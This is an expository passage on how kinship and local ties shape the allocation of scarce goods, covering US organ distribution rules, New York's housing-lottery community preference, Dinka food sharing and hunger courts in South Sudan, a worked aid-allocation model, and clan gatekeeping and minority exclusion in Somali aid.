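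In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in a New York hospital, sued because she could not get early access to lungs from donors just across the Hudson River. Within days, the national transplant network replaced the local area for lungs with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. It introduced distance rules for livers in 2020 and for kidneys in 2021. Since 2023, distance has been one factor in a single score for lungs.

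The liver rule helped very sick patients in places such as New York. Hospitals in the South and Midwest sued unsuccessfully to stop it, arguing that their often poorer and more rural patients would lose organs to big coastal cities. Supporters of local priority had also claimed that people donate more readily when organs stay in their area. The Institute of Medicine examined that claim in 1999 and found no convincing evidence for it. Distance still counts because organs deteriorate in transit, which is a medical reason unrelated to whether a patient belongs to the donor's community.

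### New York's neighbourhood preference

New York City runs lotteries for subsidized flats. From about 1988 it reserved 30% of the flats in each new building for people already living in the surrounding community district, one of 59 in the city, and in 2002 it raised the share to 50%. Suppose 100 flats attract 5,000 eligible applicants, 250 of them local. Without the preference, every applicant would have a 2% chance. With half the flats reserved, a local applicant's chance is 20% and an outsider's is about 1%.

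Three Black New Yorkers challenged the preference in 2015 as racially discriminatory. A federal court let their case proceed in *Winfield v. City of New York* (2016), and recorded that the policy's stated purpose was to help long-term residents of neighbourhoods where the city had invested. Yet someone who had moved in the month before qualified equally. City officials also argued that neighbours would oppose new buildings if they did not benefit from them.

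The most detailed account of who won and lost is in the court's 2023 ruling, *Noel v. City of New York*. The plaintiffs' expert, Andrew Beveridge, examined 168 lotteries that awarded 10,245 flats. In districts where one racial group was the majority, that group gained most from the preference. The judge, Laura Taylor Swain, concluded that the policy helped every group in some districts and hurt it in others, and rejected the claim of disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to one race.

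Those gains and losses cancel out only if the districts are equally desirable. Swain wrote that the plaintiffs' argument would have been meaningful if they had shown that some districts were inherently more desirable, but they had stopped pursuing that point. She left two other claims for trial: that the policy perpetuated segregation and that the city had discriminated on purpose. On segregation, the city's expert simulated the lotteries with and without the preference and found only a trivial difference, while Beveridge used another method.

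The case settled before trial. Under the *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024), the city admitted no liability but agreed to cap the preference at 20% of flats, and at 15% for lotteries advertised after April 2029. In the invented lottery, the 20% cap gives a local an 8% chance and an outsider about 1.7%. The city also gave up the right to seek a higher cap by citing displacement or the need to win support for new housing. According to The City (2024), a local news site, Swain approved the terms without commenting on the arguments, so no court has finally accepted or rejected the justification.

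The cap covers any advantage based on where applicants, their household members or their ancestors have lived. A preference for the grandchildren of former residents would therefore count towards the cap, and this is the closest the settlement comes to recognising kinship.

The preference is still in use at the lower level. Phipps Houses' *Affordable Housing for Rent* (2026), a notice for 146 flats in Queens, gives preference to residents of the local district for 20% of the flats and to municipal employees and military veterans for another 10%. City residents in general come ahead of outsiders. The employees' share was 5% until November 2025, when the city doubled it and added veterans, according to the city's Housing Development Corporation (HDC, 2025).

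### Supply, ownership and an exception

In most of these cases, rule-makers admit a personal tie when doing so increases the supply of the scarce good or when the good belongs to the giver. Letting living donors choose who receives their kidney meets both conditions. Israel's rule meets the first if it contributed to the rise in consent. Priority for nurses also meets the first, though nursing is more a job than a tie. Local-first organ distribution, the only one of these rules that regulators abolished, met neither condition because the organs were a pooled national resource and nobody could show that local priority produced more of them.

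New York's neighbourhood preference only partly fits. It may have enlarged the housing supply by overcoming resistance to building, but nobody has shown by how much. The housing lotteries offered about 13,400 new rental flats in 2025, after the cap on the preference was lowered, and Remapping Debate's *Will HPD resist the zombie calls to narrow the housing lottery door* (2026) counts that as a good year. But developers probably planned many of those buildings under the old cap, so the figure is weak evidence of how the preference affects supply.

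The preference for municipal employees and veterans doesn't fit the pattern. Reserving a flat for a city clerk doesn't obviously produce another flat. If owning the subsidy entitled the city to favour its own, any government could favour anyone it liked, and the ownership test would exclude nothing. Persad and colleagues class priority for veterans as reciprocity for something other than health, which seems more accurate. Governments sometimes reward membership and service directly. They may find this easier with flats than with ventilators because someone who loses a housing lottery can enter the next one.

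Food aid includes both privately held and pooled goods. Among the ten households, A2's 20 spare units belong to A2, and none of these precedents would stop A2 from giving them to A1. The agency's 150 units are pooled, like organs from deceased donors. Under the medical precedents, the agency could put A1 first for being in lineage A only if that led the lineage to release food it would otherwise have kept. Whoever proposed the rule would have to show that it had this effect.

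## How kinship sharing works in a famine

South Sudan has some of the fullest evidence on whether people with food will feed their poorer relatives when there is too little for all. Aid workers and researchers were recording how people shared food there well before the country became independent from Sudan in 2011. They have written most about the Dinka, the largest ethnic group, who keep cattle and grow sorghum. Other groups also share food, though the details differ from place to place.

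### Who owes whom

A Dinka person's closest circle of kin is the *mac thok*. Mandalazi and Guerrero, in *Socio-Cultural Determinants of Food Sharing in Southern Sudan*, describe it as parents, siblings, and siblings' families, although each person draws the boundary for themselves. Beyond it are in-laws and the clan, which people inherit from their fathers and which may include many families in one area.

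The closest blood relatives have the strongest and longest-lasting duty to help, according to Santschi, Gworo and White's *Caught Between Two Cultures* (2018). Their findings draw on interviews with aid workers, officials, church leaders and some aid recipients. Relatives share land, grain, livestock and labour, and now also salaries and school fees. People help neighbours and strangers too, but often only for a while. In Akobo, in the east, some families took in displaced strangers, including members of other ethnic groups. Kin priority, or putting relatives before non-relatives, is therefore only one part of the sharing norm.

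Much of the sharing happens at meals. Several households eat together, each bringing what it can, and a family that brings nothing still eats. Women give the young children a separate dish so they don't have to compete with older children.

In a bad season, people also borrow grain or animals from an uncle, a nephew or an in-law. Lenders generally don't expect repayment for a single tin of sorghum, but they do for more than about three. Cattle loans are more important. Relatives lend a starving family a cow in milk until the hunger ends, so the lender gives up only the milk. In the World Peace Foundation's *Guilt, shame, and maternal agency*, a Dinka writer recalls that his mother lent two cows to a neighbour in the famine of 1988 because her uncle, a chief, told her to, and that she got them back.

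### What happens to people who refuse

Someone whose relative refuses to help usually starts by talking to him. If that fails, they bring in other relatives to persuade him or condemn him in public. As a last resort, they may have an insulting song sung about him, which can hurt his chances of becoming a leader and both his and his children's chances of marrying. Some people turn to spiritual leaders, who can invoke the anger of the ancestors, and others go to the chief's court.

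Dinka speakers use the word "lion" for a person who refuses to share, because lions give nothing to others. Elsewhere in the country people speak of "eating alone". If someone gets that name, his relatives may stop protecting him or stop contributing cattle when his family needs them for a marriage. Losing that help is a heavy penalty where a groom's relatives supply most of the cattle he gives to the bride's family.

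The relatives of people who starve bear the most shame. According to the World Peace Foundation's *An exceptional farmer who survived a famine*, people sing songs against families, clans and whole sections whose members died of hunger, and the stigma lasts.

People still break the norm. The writer whose mother lent the cows met a boy in 1998 whose parents had starved and whose uncle then refused him and his sister milk. The writer's aunt remembered neighbours who starved in 1988 while their closest relatives still had cattle, and some of those relatives later left the area because they could not bear the shame. A few family memories can't show how often people refused, but they do show that shame was powerful and that people sometimes felt it only after their relatives had starved.

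### The famine of 1998

Bahr el Ghazal, in the north-west, had been at war for 15 years when famine struck in 1998. The government of Sudan and the southern rebels had fought through the critical planting months of 1997, and drought made the harvest worse. The South Sudanese scholar Luka Biong Deng recorded in *Famine in the Sudan* (1999) that the price of sorghum more than doubled in some places. Militias drove people from their homes, and the government blocked relief flights. Deng calculated that the famine killed about 78,000 people between April 1998 and January 1999. *Music and the politics of famine* (Pendle and Akoi, 2024) uses the same figure.

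Most relief came by air under Operation Lifeline Sudan, which began in 1989. WFP's staff could stay only briefly at each site, so they mostly let local leaders choose the recipients, but asked that the food go to the most vulnerable. *Targeting in Complex Emergencies* (Maxwell and Burns, 2008), a study that WFP commissioned, reports that local leaders often distributed the food as WFP required while its monitors watched, and that almost immediately afterwards the chiefs and the rebels' relief organisation held a second distribution of their own. Elsewhere the recipients redistributed the food themselves.

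Some of this sharing can be explained without Dinka culture, since most mothers anywhere might do the same in that situation. At Panthou, mothers of severely malnourished children turned down round-the-clock treatment at a feeding centre and took rations home because they were worried about their other children. Human Rights Watch's *Increasing Malnutrition in the Rural Areas Even As Relief Poured In* notes that there was no general food distribution yet, so the sick child's ration was probably feeding the whole family.

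The best-known explanation for the rest comes from *The Southern Sudan Vulnerability Study*, which Simon Harragin and Chol Changath Chol wrote for Save the Children during the famine. According to Maxwell and Burns, Harragin and Chol argued that agencies failed to target food because they misunderstood kinship and reciprocity. Agencies considered a household vulnerable if it lacked food at the time. The villagers answered, "we are all vulnerable." They knew who was richer, but they believed that everyone had a right to food and that aid from outside was a free resource for all. Sharing it also spared recipients the stigma of charity and maintained the ties that fed people in years when no aid came.

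In 2008 a group of women in the village of Wedweil told Maxwell and Burns a story to defend equal sharing. Three hungry women had gathered enough wild food for two. One gave up her share and died, and the storytellers concluded that all three should have eaten a little. Equal sharing saves all three if each can live on two thirds of a portion. Otherwise all three die, just as an even split of the agency's aid would have left all four destitute households short.

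The women also said that wealthier people had been more vulnerable in the war, because raiders took their cattle and they had never learned to find wild food. According to Deng, both rich and poor suffered in 1998, but the poor suffered more. "We are all vulnerable" was therefore not quite true, but it was closer to the truth than an agency's list of vulnerable households would suggest.

Not everyone got a share. Chiefs and relief committees put residents before displaced people and favoured the strongest clans. Within a clan, they could leave out lone old people, children without parents and women whose relatives had not taken them in, on the grounds that such people did not "belong". A chief governs an area where several unrelated groups graze their cattle, but he belongs to one of the clans and puts it first in a shortage. Maxwell and Burns doubt that any other method would have reached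 the right households either, given how little food there was and how much people disputed the population figures.

Maxwell and Burns, citing Deng, give one local name for the famine as *cok dakruai*. It refers to broken relationships, because people had so little left that they could no longer return one another's help. In Warrap, part of the same region, people called it *makrup*, the hunger that covered the whole place and left nowhere to go for food. Sharing among relatives protects people when misfortune hits some of them and spares the others, but the 1998 famine spared too few for this to work.

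### Ration dilution or insurance

Maxwell and Burns looked at 22 monitoring reports that WFP's distribution staff wrote in four regions between 1997 and 2001. Nineteen described redistribution, sharing or some indirect transfer of food aid. This is good evidence that the practice was common, and not only among the Dinka, but poor evidence of how much food changed hands, because one gift to a neighbour and a chief's collection from a whole village would each count as an incident. Soldiers also took a share of the food through a levy called *tayeen*. Maxwell and Burns treat this levy as separate from sharing but admit that sharing and diversion are often hard to tell apart.

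Agencies call the result of this sharing ration dilution. If a family splits a full ration with three other families, each gets a quarter, so the neediest household is poorly fed even though the agency paid to find it. Maxwell and Burns answer that the agency is considering one season, while the family is thinking about many. A gift now strengthens a tie that the giver may need later, which makes the giver less vulnerable in the long run.

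Sharing a ration with relatives is a kind of informal insurance. Sharing also made sense because there was so little aid. Across Sudan between 1992 and 1998, relief food covered less than 8% of what each targeted recipient needed in a year. Anyone who offended their relatives by keeping a whole ration would have put their other sources of food at risk for a small amount of aid.

Recipients share cash in a similar way. Agencies hope they will invest it in a shop, seeds or schooling, but Santschi and colleagues report that it soon goes to other people, sometimes to settle old debts. An aid worker told them that cash transfers still work in South Sudan, but differently. It is plausible that sharing acts as insurance, but the evidence is mostly what people told researchers, not records of whether givers later received help themselves.

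The insurance argument is weakest for small children. In 2004, a feeding programme run by the charity Concern had recovery rates below standard, and some children became severely malnourished while receiving rations. Mandalazi and Guerrero found that mothers cooked the programme's flour into porridge, which all the children at the shared meal ate. A malnourished child who gets a quarter of the porridge may die before the family can share food in return.

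Mothers seldom shared the therapeutic paste that came in individual packets, which health workers had presented as medicine. The sharing norm evidently covers food more than medicine, so an agency that needs one particular child to eat something can present it as medicine, although it can't do this with bulk grain such as sorghum.

If people are going to share a ration anyway, an agency gains little by choosing recipients carefully. A food security analyst cited by Maxwell and Burns thought that in southern Sudan it was better to give every household a large amount at the hungriest time of year than to give a few households small amounts over many months. That is close to the equal ration that refugees in Kakuma wanted to keep.

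### The hunger courts

Dinka families can sue for food in chiefs' courts, the lowest level of South Sudan's legal system. When hunger is severe, some of these courts postpone divorce and theft cases and mainly hear those that will get food or cattle to hungry people. Deng observed such hunger courts in 1998.

Twenty years later, *Chiefs' Courts, Hunger, and Improving Humanitarian Programming in South Sudan* (Newton, Mawien and colleagues, 2021) found them in the same area. Researchers sat in on 246 cases, 120 of them about hunger, in Gogrial East, a county in Warrap, in 2018 and 2019. The team combined these observations with 33,108 household interviews from four rounds of a national food survey.

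In a typical case, the claimant describes the hunger at home, and the relative either disputes it or claims to be poor too. Anyone present may comment, which discourages exaggeration. The chief rules in public, usually after an hour or two, and tells the relative to hand over the food or animals within days. He may threaten to send police to seize them. In one case, a court ordered a man to give his poorer older brother two months of sorghum, enough to last until the harvest. In another, described in an LSE blog post (2018), a hungry widow sued a senior general from her clan. He didn't turn up, and the court gave her a milking cow from his herd.

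The courts also separate urgent claims from debts that can wait. When a man with hungry children asked for the return of a cow he had lent, he got the cow, but the chiefs told him to come back later about the calves it had borne since, because his children did not need those to survive.

Accounts of the penalties differ. The 2018 LSE post mentions public shaming but no explicit punishment for relatives who had neglected someone. Newton and colleagues, drawing on another nine months of hearings, found that the courts often also fined the losing relative for failing to help before being told to. In the one survey round that covered this, about 89% of people's successful attempts to get help from a leader or court led to some extra penalty for the other side.

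The chiefs judged hunger much as specialists do. Aid agencies grade it on an international five-phase scale, and find it hard to tell phase 4 (emergency) from phase 5 (catastrophe or famine). Researchers had proposed eight signs to help classify households on the border between the two, such as many dependants for each worker, a recently widowed mother, or people too weak to stand. The chiefs' courts considered seven of these signs directly and the other indirectly.

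The court often went into more detail than an agency would. An agency might count dependants, whereas the court discussed them by name and argued about which of them could work. It also asked about the wider family, so it would have noticed a generous brother whom a proxy means test misses. But Newton and colleagues compared only criteria, so an agency might still have ranked the same families differently.

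The courts also responded sooner than aid organisations. One chief opened his in May 2018, after a growing number of hungry families came to his home asking to eat with him. Gray, Madut and colleagues note in *Hunger Courts and Humanitarian Action in South Sudan* that aid organisations were largely absent at the time, and that the household surveys they rely on did not cover the area until months later.

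In the national survey, about 7% of households reported turning to a community leader or court in the previous 30 days because they lacked food.

| Level of hunger | Households interviewed | Had turned to a leader or court |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal | 2,530 | 1.2% |
| 2, stressed | 11,708 | 5.1% |
| 3, crisis | 17,659 | 9.1% |
| 4, emergency | 724 | 19.3% |
| 5, catastrophe or famine | 487 | 18.3% |

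Hungrier households use leaders and courts more. However, the question covers any help sought from a leader, not just hunger courts. It may also miss some successful claimants, since a family that won a milking cow two months earlier would have had no reason to go back.

Nearly all of the 120 claims in Gogrial East succeeded, but across the country only about a third of attempts did in the survey round that included the question. The success rate was roughly three quarters in Unity State and one quarter in neighbouring Jonglei.

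### When relatives have nothing left

The dip between phases 4 and 5 in the table is small enough to be chance. In Pibor, a county in the east, the fall was much larger. About 22% of households there had turned to a leader or court at phase 2, 43% at phase 3, none at phase 4 and 10% at phase 5. Newton and colleagues suggest that in places like this hunger may have become so widespread that no one had food left to claim. An expert committee concluded that famine had probably occurred in Pibor in late 2020, after these surveys.

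That reading fits the name of the 1998 famine, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey aimed for 108 households per county in each round, so the figures for Pibor's hungriest people probably come from few families. In Fangak, another very hungry county, use kept rising with hunger and reached 83% at phase 5. Fighting can also stop the courts from sitting, as it did in part of Warrap in early 2021. So a fall in use could mean that relatives have run out of food, that the judges have fled, or that very few people answered the question.

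The courts can also exclude hungry people whose neighbours have food. In Gogrial East, claims succeeded only against relatives on the father's side, unless the other person already owed the claimant something. When someone sued the wrong person, the chiefs told them whom to sue instead, but this didn't help people with no such relative nearby. Families with only poor relatives were hardly better off. Clans often span several chiefdoms, so people from the worst-hit chiefdom went to court in neighbouring areas where their clan still had food, but people whose whole clan was hungry could not. Court fees kept out fewer people, since they were under a dollar and chiefs sometimes waived them.

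Naomi Pendle, who also worked on the 2021 study, argues in *Law and famine* (2023) that the courts have kept social networks working and upheld the authority of chiefs through the crisis. But she also asks whether the courts shift the blame for famine from the wars and economies that cause it to the victims' families. A court might, for example, shame a man for neglecting his brother's widow even though he did not start the war that emptied the granaries. Pendle and Akoi found the same shift of blame in Dinka songs, some of which mock soldiers for taking food, but many of which shame families. Pendle and Akoi argue that a family too ashamed to speak about a death from hunger is less likely to protest against the people responsible for it.

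A busy hunger court is therefore a sign of political failure as well as solidarity, though this is no objection to the widow receiving the cow from the general. An agency would be wrong to take a busy court as proof that people can look after themselves.

### One's own grain and other people's aid

South Sudanese people have a duty to share what is theirs with their kin, but Santschi and colleagues found that custom does not require officials to feed their own relatives first. People widely see it as illegitimate when someone handing out a public resource, including aid, favours relatives, in-laws, friends or political allies, because this leaves out those without connections. They expect leaders to represent the whole community.

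People punish diverting aid in the same way as refusing to share with relatives. In Akobo in the 1990s, residents accused a local employee of an aid agency of selling food aid and giving it to his own people, and they made up a song about him. They could also have made up a song about him if he had refused his relatives a share of his own sorghum. The phrase "eating alone" describes both a man who keeps his grain from his brother and an official who keeps public money for himself.

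The distinction makes sense because a man who gives his cousin a sack of his own grain has less for himself, but if he gives away a sack of the agency's grain, a stranger has less.

The study is limited because many of its interviewees worked for aid organisations, which train their staff to disapprove of favouritism. Santschi and colleagues also note that people who lose from favouritism complain much more than those who gain, so opinions depend partly on who has just received what. Interviewees were readier to forgive a desperate person who took a little than a powerful one who took a lot. Relatives put heavy pressure on anyone with a salary or a say over an aid list, and under that pressure people may do what they condemn, as can happen with officials anywhere.

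People still make this distinction in the present aid crisis. *Lessons for A System Under Pressure* (Bottjen, Ezron and Gony, 2026), published by the Conflict Sensitivity Resource Facility in March, draws on 37 interviews and seven group discussions from the start of the year. It describes kinship as a means of survival and a source of accountability between relatives, and reports that people also recognise nepotism as a harm. Agencies often still rely on chiefs and local authorities to draw up recipient lists. The authorities are keenest to control lists for food and cash, although some chiefs would rather not be involved when there is too little for everyone.

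Bottjen and colleagues add that people in some places now see chiefs as answering more to the state than to their communities. An interviewee in the town of Bentiu complained that block leaders in the displacement camp "have everything and they are getting married every year". Marriage requires cattle, so the complaint amounts to an accusation of theft.

Chiefs also take the blame for decisions they didn't make. *Why do chiefs matter for aid actors and conflict sensitivity?* (Santschi, 2023) describes a 2009 meeting at which an agency told chiefs what it would give and to whom, and left them to announce it. Women who did not meet the agency's criteria accused their chief of stealing the aid.

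Santschi also warns that giving aid only to the poorest can weaken the duty to share. A chief has to be able to tell richer households to help poorer ones, and richer households are less willing to listen if they see the poor receiving aid while they get nothing. An agency therefore can't assume that local sharing will stay the same regardless of how it distributes aid.

### The ten households with sharing

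The kin-blind agency drew lots among A1, B1, D1 and D2 and left one of them with 10 units. Suppose it takes relatives into account instead. Five households in lineage A each have 20 units to spare, more than enough to bring A1 up to the 60 units it needs. The agency therefore gives 50 units each to B1, D1 and D2, and relies on A1's relatives to feed A1.

This rule does the opposite of favouring kin. A1 comes last because it has relatives with food, and D1 and D2 come first partly because they have no such relatives. The rule also fits the distinction Santschi and colleagues found, because A2 to A6 share their own food while the agency's food goes to those who have nobody else to ask.

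If each lineage pools everything it has, lineage A has 68.3 units per household and lineage B has 65. D1 and D2 have 60 each, so nobody falls short. If nobody shares, only A1 falls short. The table compares this with the lottery.

| What people do after the distribution | Households below 60 if the agency counts on lineage A | Households below 60 after the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 1 (A1) | 1 |
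| Each lineage pools its food | 0 | 1 on average |
| All ten households pool their food | 0 | 0 |

When lineages pool, the lottery leaves an average of 1 household short, but the number depends on which household loses the draw. If A1 loses, its relatives feed it and nobody falls short. If D1 or D2 loses, only that household falls short. If B1 loses, lineage B has 80 units for two households, and both fall short with 40 each. The average is therefore (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1. If B2 gave away only its 10 spare units, only B1 would fall short in that last case, and the average would be 0.75.

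Now let *p* be the probability that the sharing norm holds. When the agency counts on lineage A, the expected number of households below 60 is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*.

The lottery's figure is 1 whether or not the norm holds. On this measure, counting on relatives does better than the lottery if there is any chance that they will share, and equally well if there is none.

But the new rule improves the total by putting all the risk on one identifiable family, A1, when the lottery would have spread it over several. Under the lottery, A1 goes hungry only if it loses the draw and its relatives also refuse to share, a chance of (1 − *p*) ÷ 4. Under the new rule the chance is 1 − *p*, four times as high. If relatives keep the norm eight times in ten, A1's risk rises from 5% to 20%, while B1, D1 and D2, which each had a 25% chance of going short under the lottery, are now safe. If A1's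 relatives refuse, people will probably blame them, as Pendle fears, although the agency is also responsible, because it chose to rely on them.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same whatever the agency does. If Santschi is right, A2 to A6 may become less willing to help after watching all the aid go to other families. A chief or a hunger court could raise *p* again by ordering them to share. The agency could lower A1's risk by holding some food in reserve until it knows whether A2 to A6 have shared, because if it gives out all 150 units on the first day, it will have none left to correct a mistake.

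A worse harvest would make the rule fail even if everybody kept the norm. Lineage A's six households need 360 units in total, so A2 to A6 must hold at least 70 each to cover A1. If they hold 65 instead of 80 and the lineage pools its food, each household gets 55.8 units and all six fall short. Real hunger has no such sharp threshold, and six slightly underfed families may do better than one starving one. Still, a modest loss in each store means that a lineage that could feed everyone can no longer fully feed all its households by sharing equally. An agency that kept relying on relatives because they had coped the year before would miss this change.

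If all ten households pool their food, each has 66 units no matter which households received the agency's 150, so careful targeting is pointless. The villagers in Bahr el Ghazal wanted this result when they said that everyone was vulnerable. Pooling feeds D1 and D2 only if the two lineages count them as part of the village.

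## People outside the kin group and disagreement within it

An agency that wants to follow a local sharing norm has to learn it from somebody, usually an elder, a chief or a camp leader, who speaks for only some of the people there. Households like D1 and D2 have no kin nearby, so under a norm of sharing among relatives they have nobody to ask for help. A minority may have many relatives nearby but live under a larger group that controls the land and the aid lists. Women, young people and poorer families may be full members of a lineage but have had no say in its rules. These problems are separate, so putting a minority elder on a committee, for instance, does not help a woman in his own group whom he ignores.

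### Clan and survival in Somalia

Most Somalis belong to one of four major clan families: the Dir, the Hawiye, the Darod, and the Digil and Mirifle. Each divides into smaller branches. According to Minority Rights Group, a human rights organisation, when someone gets a job or other resource, their close relatives have the strongest claim to their help.

Several minorities stand outside this system. *Minority exclusion in Somalia* (Thomas and Eno, 2022) lists among them the Bantu, many of whom farm along the southern rivers, and the Gabooye, Tumaal and Yibir, whose ancestors did work that the major clans considered unclean. Under a political deal called the 4.5 formula, each major clan family gets one share of power and all the minorities together get half a share. *Minority Inclusion Learning* (Thomas and Eno, 2025) reports a widespread ban on marriage between minorities and major clans,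 which often prevents minorities from marrying into a stronger family the way a stranger elsewhere might.

Help from relatives affected who survived the famine of 2011, which killed roughly 250,000 people. Nisar Majid writes in Sooha's *Somalia on the brink of famine* (2022) that most of the dead were Bantu or Digil and Mirifle, as in the famine of 1991–92. These groups may make up over 40% of the population. Families with even a distant relative in a town job, in business or abroad could turn to them for crucial support. The worst-hit groups had few such relatives because they had largely missed out on education and emigration. They also lived mainly in the rural south, where the famine struck, so location probably explains part of the difference in deaths.

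*Somali capacities to respond to crisis are changing* (Hailey, Mosel and colleagues, 2023) looks at how three branches of the Digil and Mirifle had fared since 2011. Members of the Leysan branch had moved into business, government and aid work. Leysan elders said that when more than 500 Leysan households had to flee to Baidoa, a city in the south, their clan gave them shelter and two months of food before any agency helped. The Gelidle, another of the branches, had only two business people and fewer than ten aid workers in Baidoa, by one member's count. Even if both groups follow the sharing norm equally faithfully, a hungry Leysan family can expect more help.

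### Camp owners and recipient lists

People who flee to Mogadishu often lose whatever influence their clan gave them at home. *Clan connections and access to resources* (2026), from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), describes new arrivals staying for days or weeks with relatives or former neighbours who already live in a camp. Those who know nobody struggle to find housing. A woman named Amino, whose family lost its sheep to drought and disease in Ethiopia, told Radio Ergo (2025) that they had received no aid since reaching a camp in Puntland, in northern Somalia.

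Many camps in Mogadishu and Baidoa are businesses. The Somali Cash Consortium's *Role of Gatekeepers in Somalia* (2024), based on more than 60 interviews, explains how they work. A camp owner, or gatekeeper, rents land, digs a few latrines, registers the camp and may pay brokers to bring people in. This costs $1,000 to $5,000. The owner then lobbies agencies for aid and takes a share, most commonly half. At that rate, a family keeps $50 of every $100, the owner keeps $20, and $10 each goes to rent, security, and local officials or aid staff.

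Some residents think the owner's cut is reasonable because the owner brought in the aid and helped them when they arrived. Others call it extortion. Owners threaten to evict anyone who reveals the payments, so when a resident defends them, an interviewer can't easily tell whether the resident is grateful or afraid.

The consortium calls the 50% cut the dominant arrangement in Baidoa, but only 1.2% of the recipients whom Thomas and Eno's team interviewed there in 2024 reported paying a gatekeeper rent out of their food aid. Fear may explain the difference, though Thomas and Eno suggest that public debate may have reduced the practice. Their sample also came from Swiss-funded projects, which pay unusual attention to minorities.

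Thomas and Majid, in *Powerful networks impose taxes on aid in Somalia* (2023), argue that gatekeepers in Mogadishu belong to wider networks within the Hawiye clan that dominate land, business, militias and local government. Most displaced people there are Bantu or Digil and Mirifle. The researcher Erik Bryld had argued that some gatekeepers provide services in return for what they take, and that agencies should work to improve the system. Thomas and Majid reply that, as a first step, agencies could pay landowners openly so that families don't have to pay rent out of a minimum ration. The consortium's researchers think exploitation is less severe in Baidoa, where hosts and displaced people mostly belong to the same clan family.

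In smaller towns, clans compete for places on the list instead. One local official in Belet Hawa, near the Kenyan border, estimated how 1,000 aid cards might be divided. The aid organisation would take 200 to settle its own problems, including pressure from clans, and the local authority would take another 200. Village and camp leaders would take 100 to 200, leaving 400 to 500 for the intended families. He added that most of the diverted cards still go to somebody, though not necessarily to the people the agency meant to help.

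A dispute in Somaliland shows how much the distribution of aid can depend on which elders an agency consults. In late 2021, an organisation working for WFP planned to give cash to 500 households at a site with two camps, one mostly from a major clan and the other mostly Gabooye. Elders and local officials drew up a list that included only 18 households from the Gabooye camp, although assessors had found that its residents qualified. People still dispute whether that camp should have had all 500 places or only some. When DYDO, a minority-led organisation, challenged the list, it repeatedly heard that community elders had approved it. Residents of the Gabooye camp said that nobody representing them had been consulted.

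WFP paused the distribution, and people warned of violence if the other 482 households got nothing. The eventual compromise gave 100 places to minorities and 400 to households on the original list. By then, many of the Gabooye families had moved away.

In the southern port of Kismayo, members of a Bantu community told Thomas and Eno's team that when people missed out on supplies, camp officials told them to share what their relatives had received. The officials were using the sharing norm to excuse an exclusion error.

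Survey evidence of clan bias is less clear. Samuel Hall's *Targeting Evaluation of Somalia’s Shock-Responsive Safety Net for Human Capital Project (SNHCP)* (2022) covered 3,171 households and community leaders in 93 villages. The programme paid $20 a month to poor families with young children, and village committees helped select the families. In two states, Hiirshabelle and Jubaland, majority-clan households made up a significantly larger share of recipients than of non-recipients. Favouritism could explain this, but so could differences in who met the criteria.

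### Complaint lines that minorities don't use

A family wrongly left off an aid list could in principle complain, but a 2021 survey of 1,991 people, which Thomas and Eno reproduce in part, found that people in minority settlements were the least likely to know how to do so.

| Where people lived | Knew how to complain | Had complained, among those who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Minority settlements | 40% | 63% |
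| Host communities, mainly major clans | 45% | 76% |
| Displacement camps, mixed | 53% | 72% |

Among people who had received aid, those in minority settlements were slightly more likely than others to know of a complaint channel (86% against 82%), but they used the channels less. People seem to learn how to complain mostly by receiving aid, which doesn't help anyone left off the list.

Thomas and Eno's partners then held 34 focus groups with 374 members of minorities, nearly all living in camps. About half had used a complaint channel. Of these, 73% reported at least one positive response, 68% a complaint that changed nothing, and 47% reprisals or another bad outcome, most often the loss of aid. These figures overlap because one person could describe several complaints. A quarter of the women said that past reprisals against themselves or others made them unwilling to complain. The team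 also filmed camp residents calling several helplines. Either nobody answered or a recording invited them to leave a message, and no one called back within three weeks.

Camp agencies reported very different results for the first half of 2022. They counted 31,600 complaints and reported that 99% of complainants were satisfied. Thomas and Eno attribute the gap at least partly to how each side collected its data. An agency's log covers only complaints that reached the agency, so it misses the unanswered calls.

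By 2024 there were signs of improvement. For a later study, Thomas and Eno's team interviewed 170 people in Baidoa, 187 in the Bakool region and 95 in Puntland. They found that minorities were as likely as others to know how to give feedback, and saw no sign that they were less willing to give it. But the team drew its interviewees from lists of people already taking part in projects, so it could not find out whether excluded families had a way to complain. In Bakool, 7% of minority households and no majority households reported giving gatekeepers part of their aid for something other than rent.

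Clan is one of several barriers to aid. UNHCR's *Community Perception Survey Analysis 2024* (2025), which planned a sample of 3,776 people in ten districts, found that only 31% knew of a way to report problems such as corruption and exclusion. Asked which groups were most likely to miss out on aid, 52% named old people, about 41% named disabled people, about 41% named the newly displaced, and about 35% named minority clans.

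### Members who had no say

Researchers' knowledge of clan norms comes largely from older men. Hailey and colleagues interviewed male elders about the history of their clans, and asked women about their own lives and households. One Leysan elder said that a Leysan person would rarely die of hunger unless they had kept the problem secret, but a Leysan widow might describe her relatives differently.

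People invited to a meeting may not speak. At the Puntland meetings, which were about local government, 45% of majority-clan women said they had come mainly to express their views, compared with 17% of minority women. In the 2022 focus groups, women were more likely than men to prefer complaining through an elder (14% against 6%), though this is of little use for complaints about that elder.

Giving women the job of choosing recipients can harm them. Maxwell and Burns describe relief committees of seven women and six men that WFP and the rebels' relief organisation introduced in southern Sudan in 1994. In some areas, villagers elected a *tieng wai*, or "woman with a stick", on the day of the distribution. Officials told her how many households to choose, but she could not find out how everyone in the village was living. When there was too little food, people blamed her. The chiefs' system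 gives women a vote, but nobody can vote before initiation into adulthood. The chief also names the local leader hungry families turn to first.

People may also disagree about what is fair. In Wath Malual, a village in South Sudan, floods in 2007 displaced 46 of 99 households. Villagers told Maxwell and Burns that 19 of the displaced households had received no aid, while 40 of the others had. One person wanted to serve the displaced first and share what was left. Another thought it too difficult to discriminate among relatives and neighbours, and preferred equal shares. A woman defended giving food to households that had not been flooded, because some of them had shared the little they had with people who were. An agency that asked only one of them about the local norm could have heard any of these answers.

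### Registration without a chief

Maxwell and Burns also found two places in South Sudan where displaced or returning people got onto aid lists without relying on local chiefs. In February 2008, more than 2,000 people fled to Juba from attacks by the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, and many gathered near a church at Jebel Kujur. Officials had registered about 450, but when word spread that WFP was bringing food, 2,440 people lined up, many of them Juba residents. Officials could not tell who was displaced, called the police to keep order and suspended the distribution.

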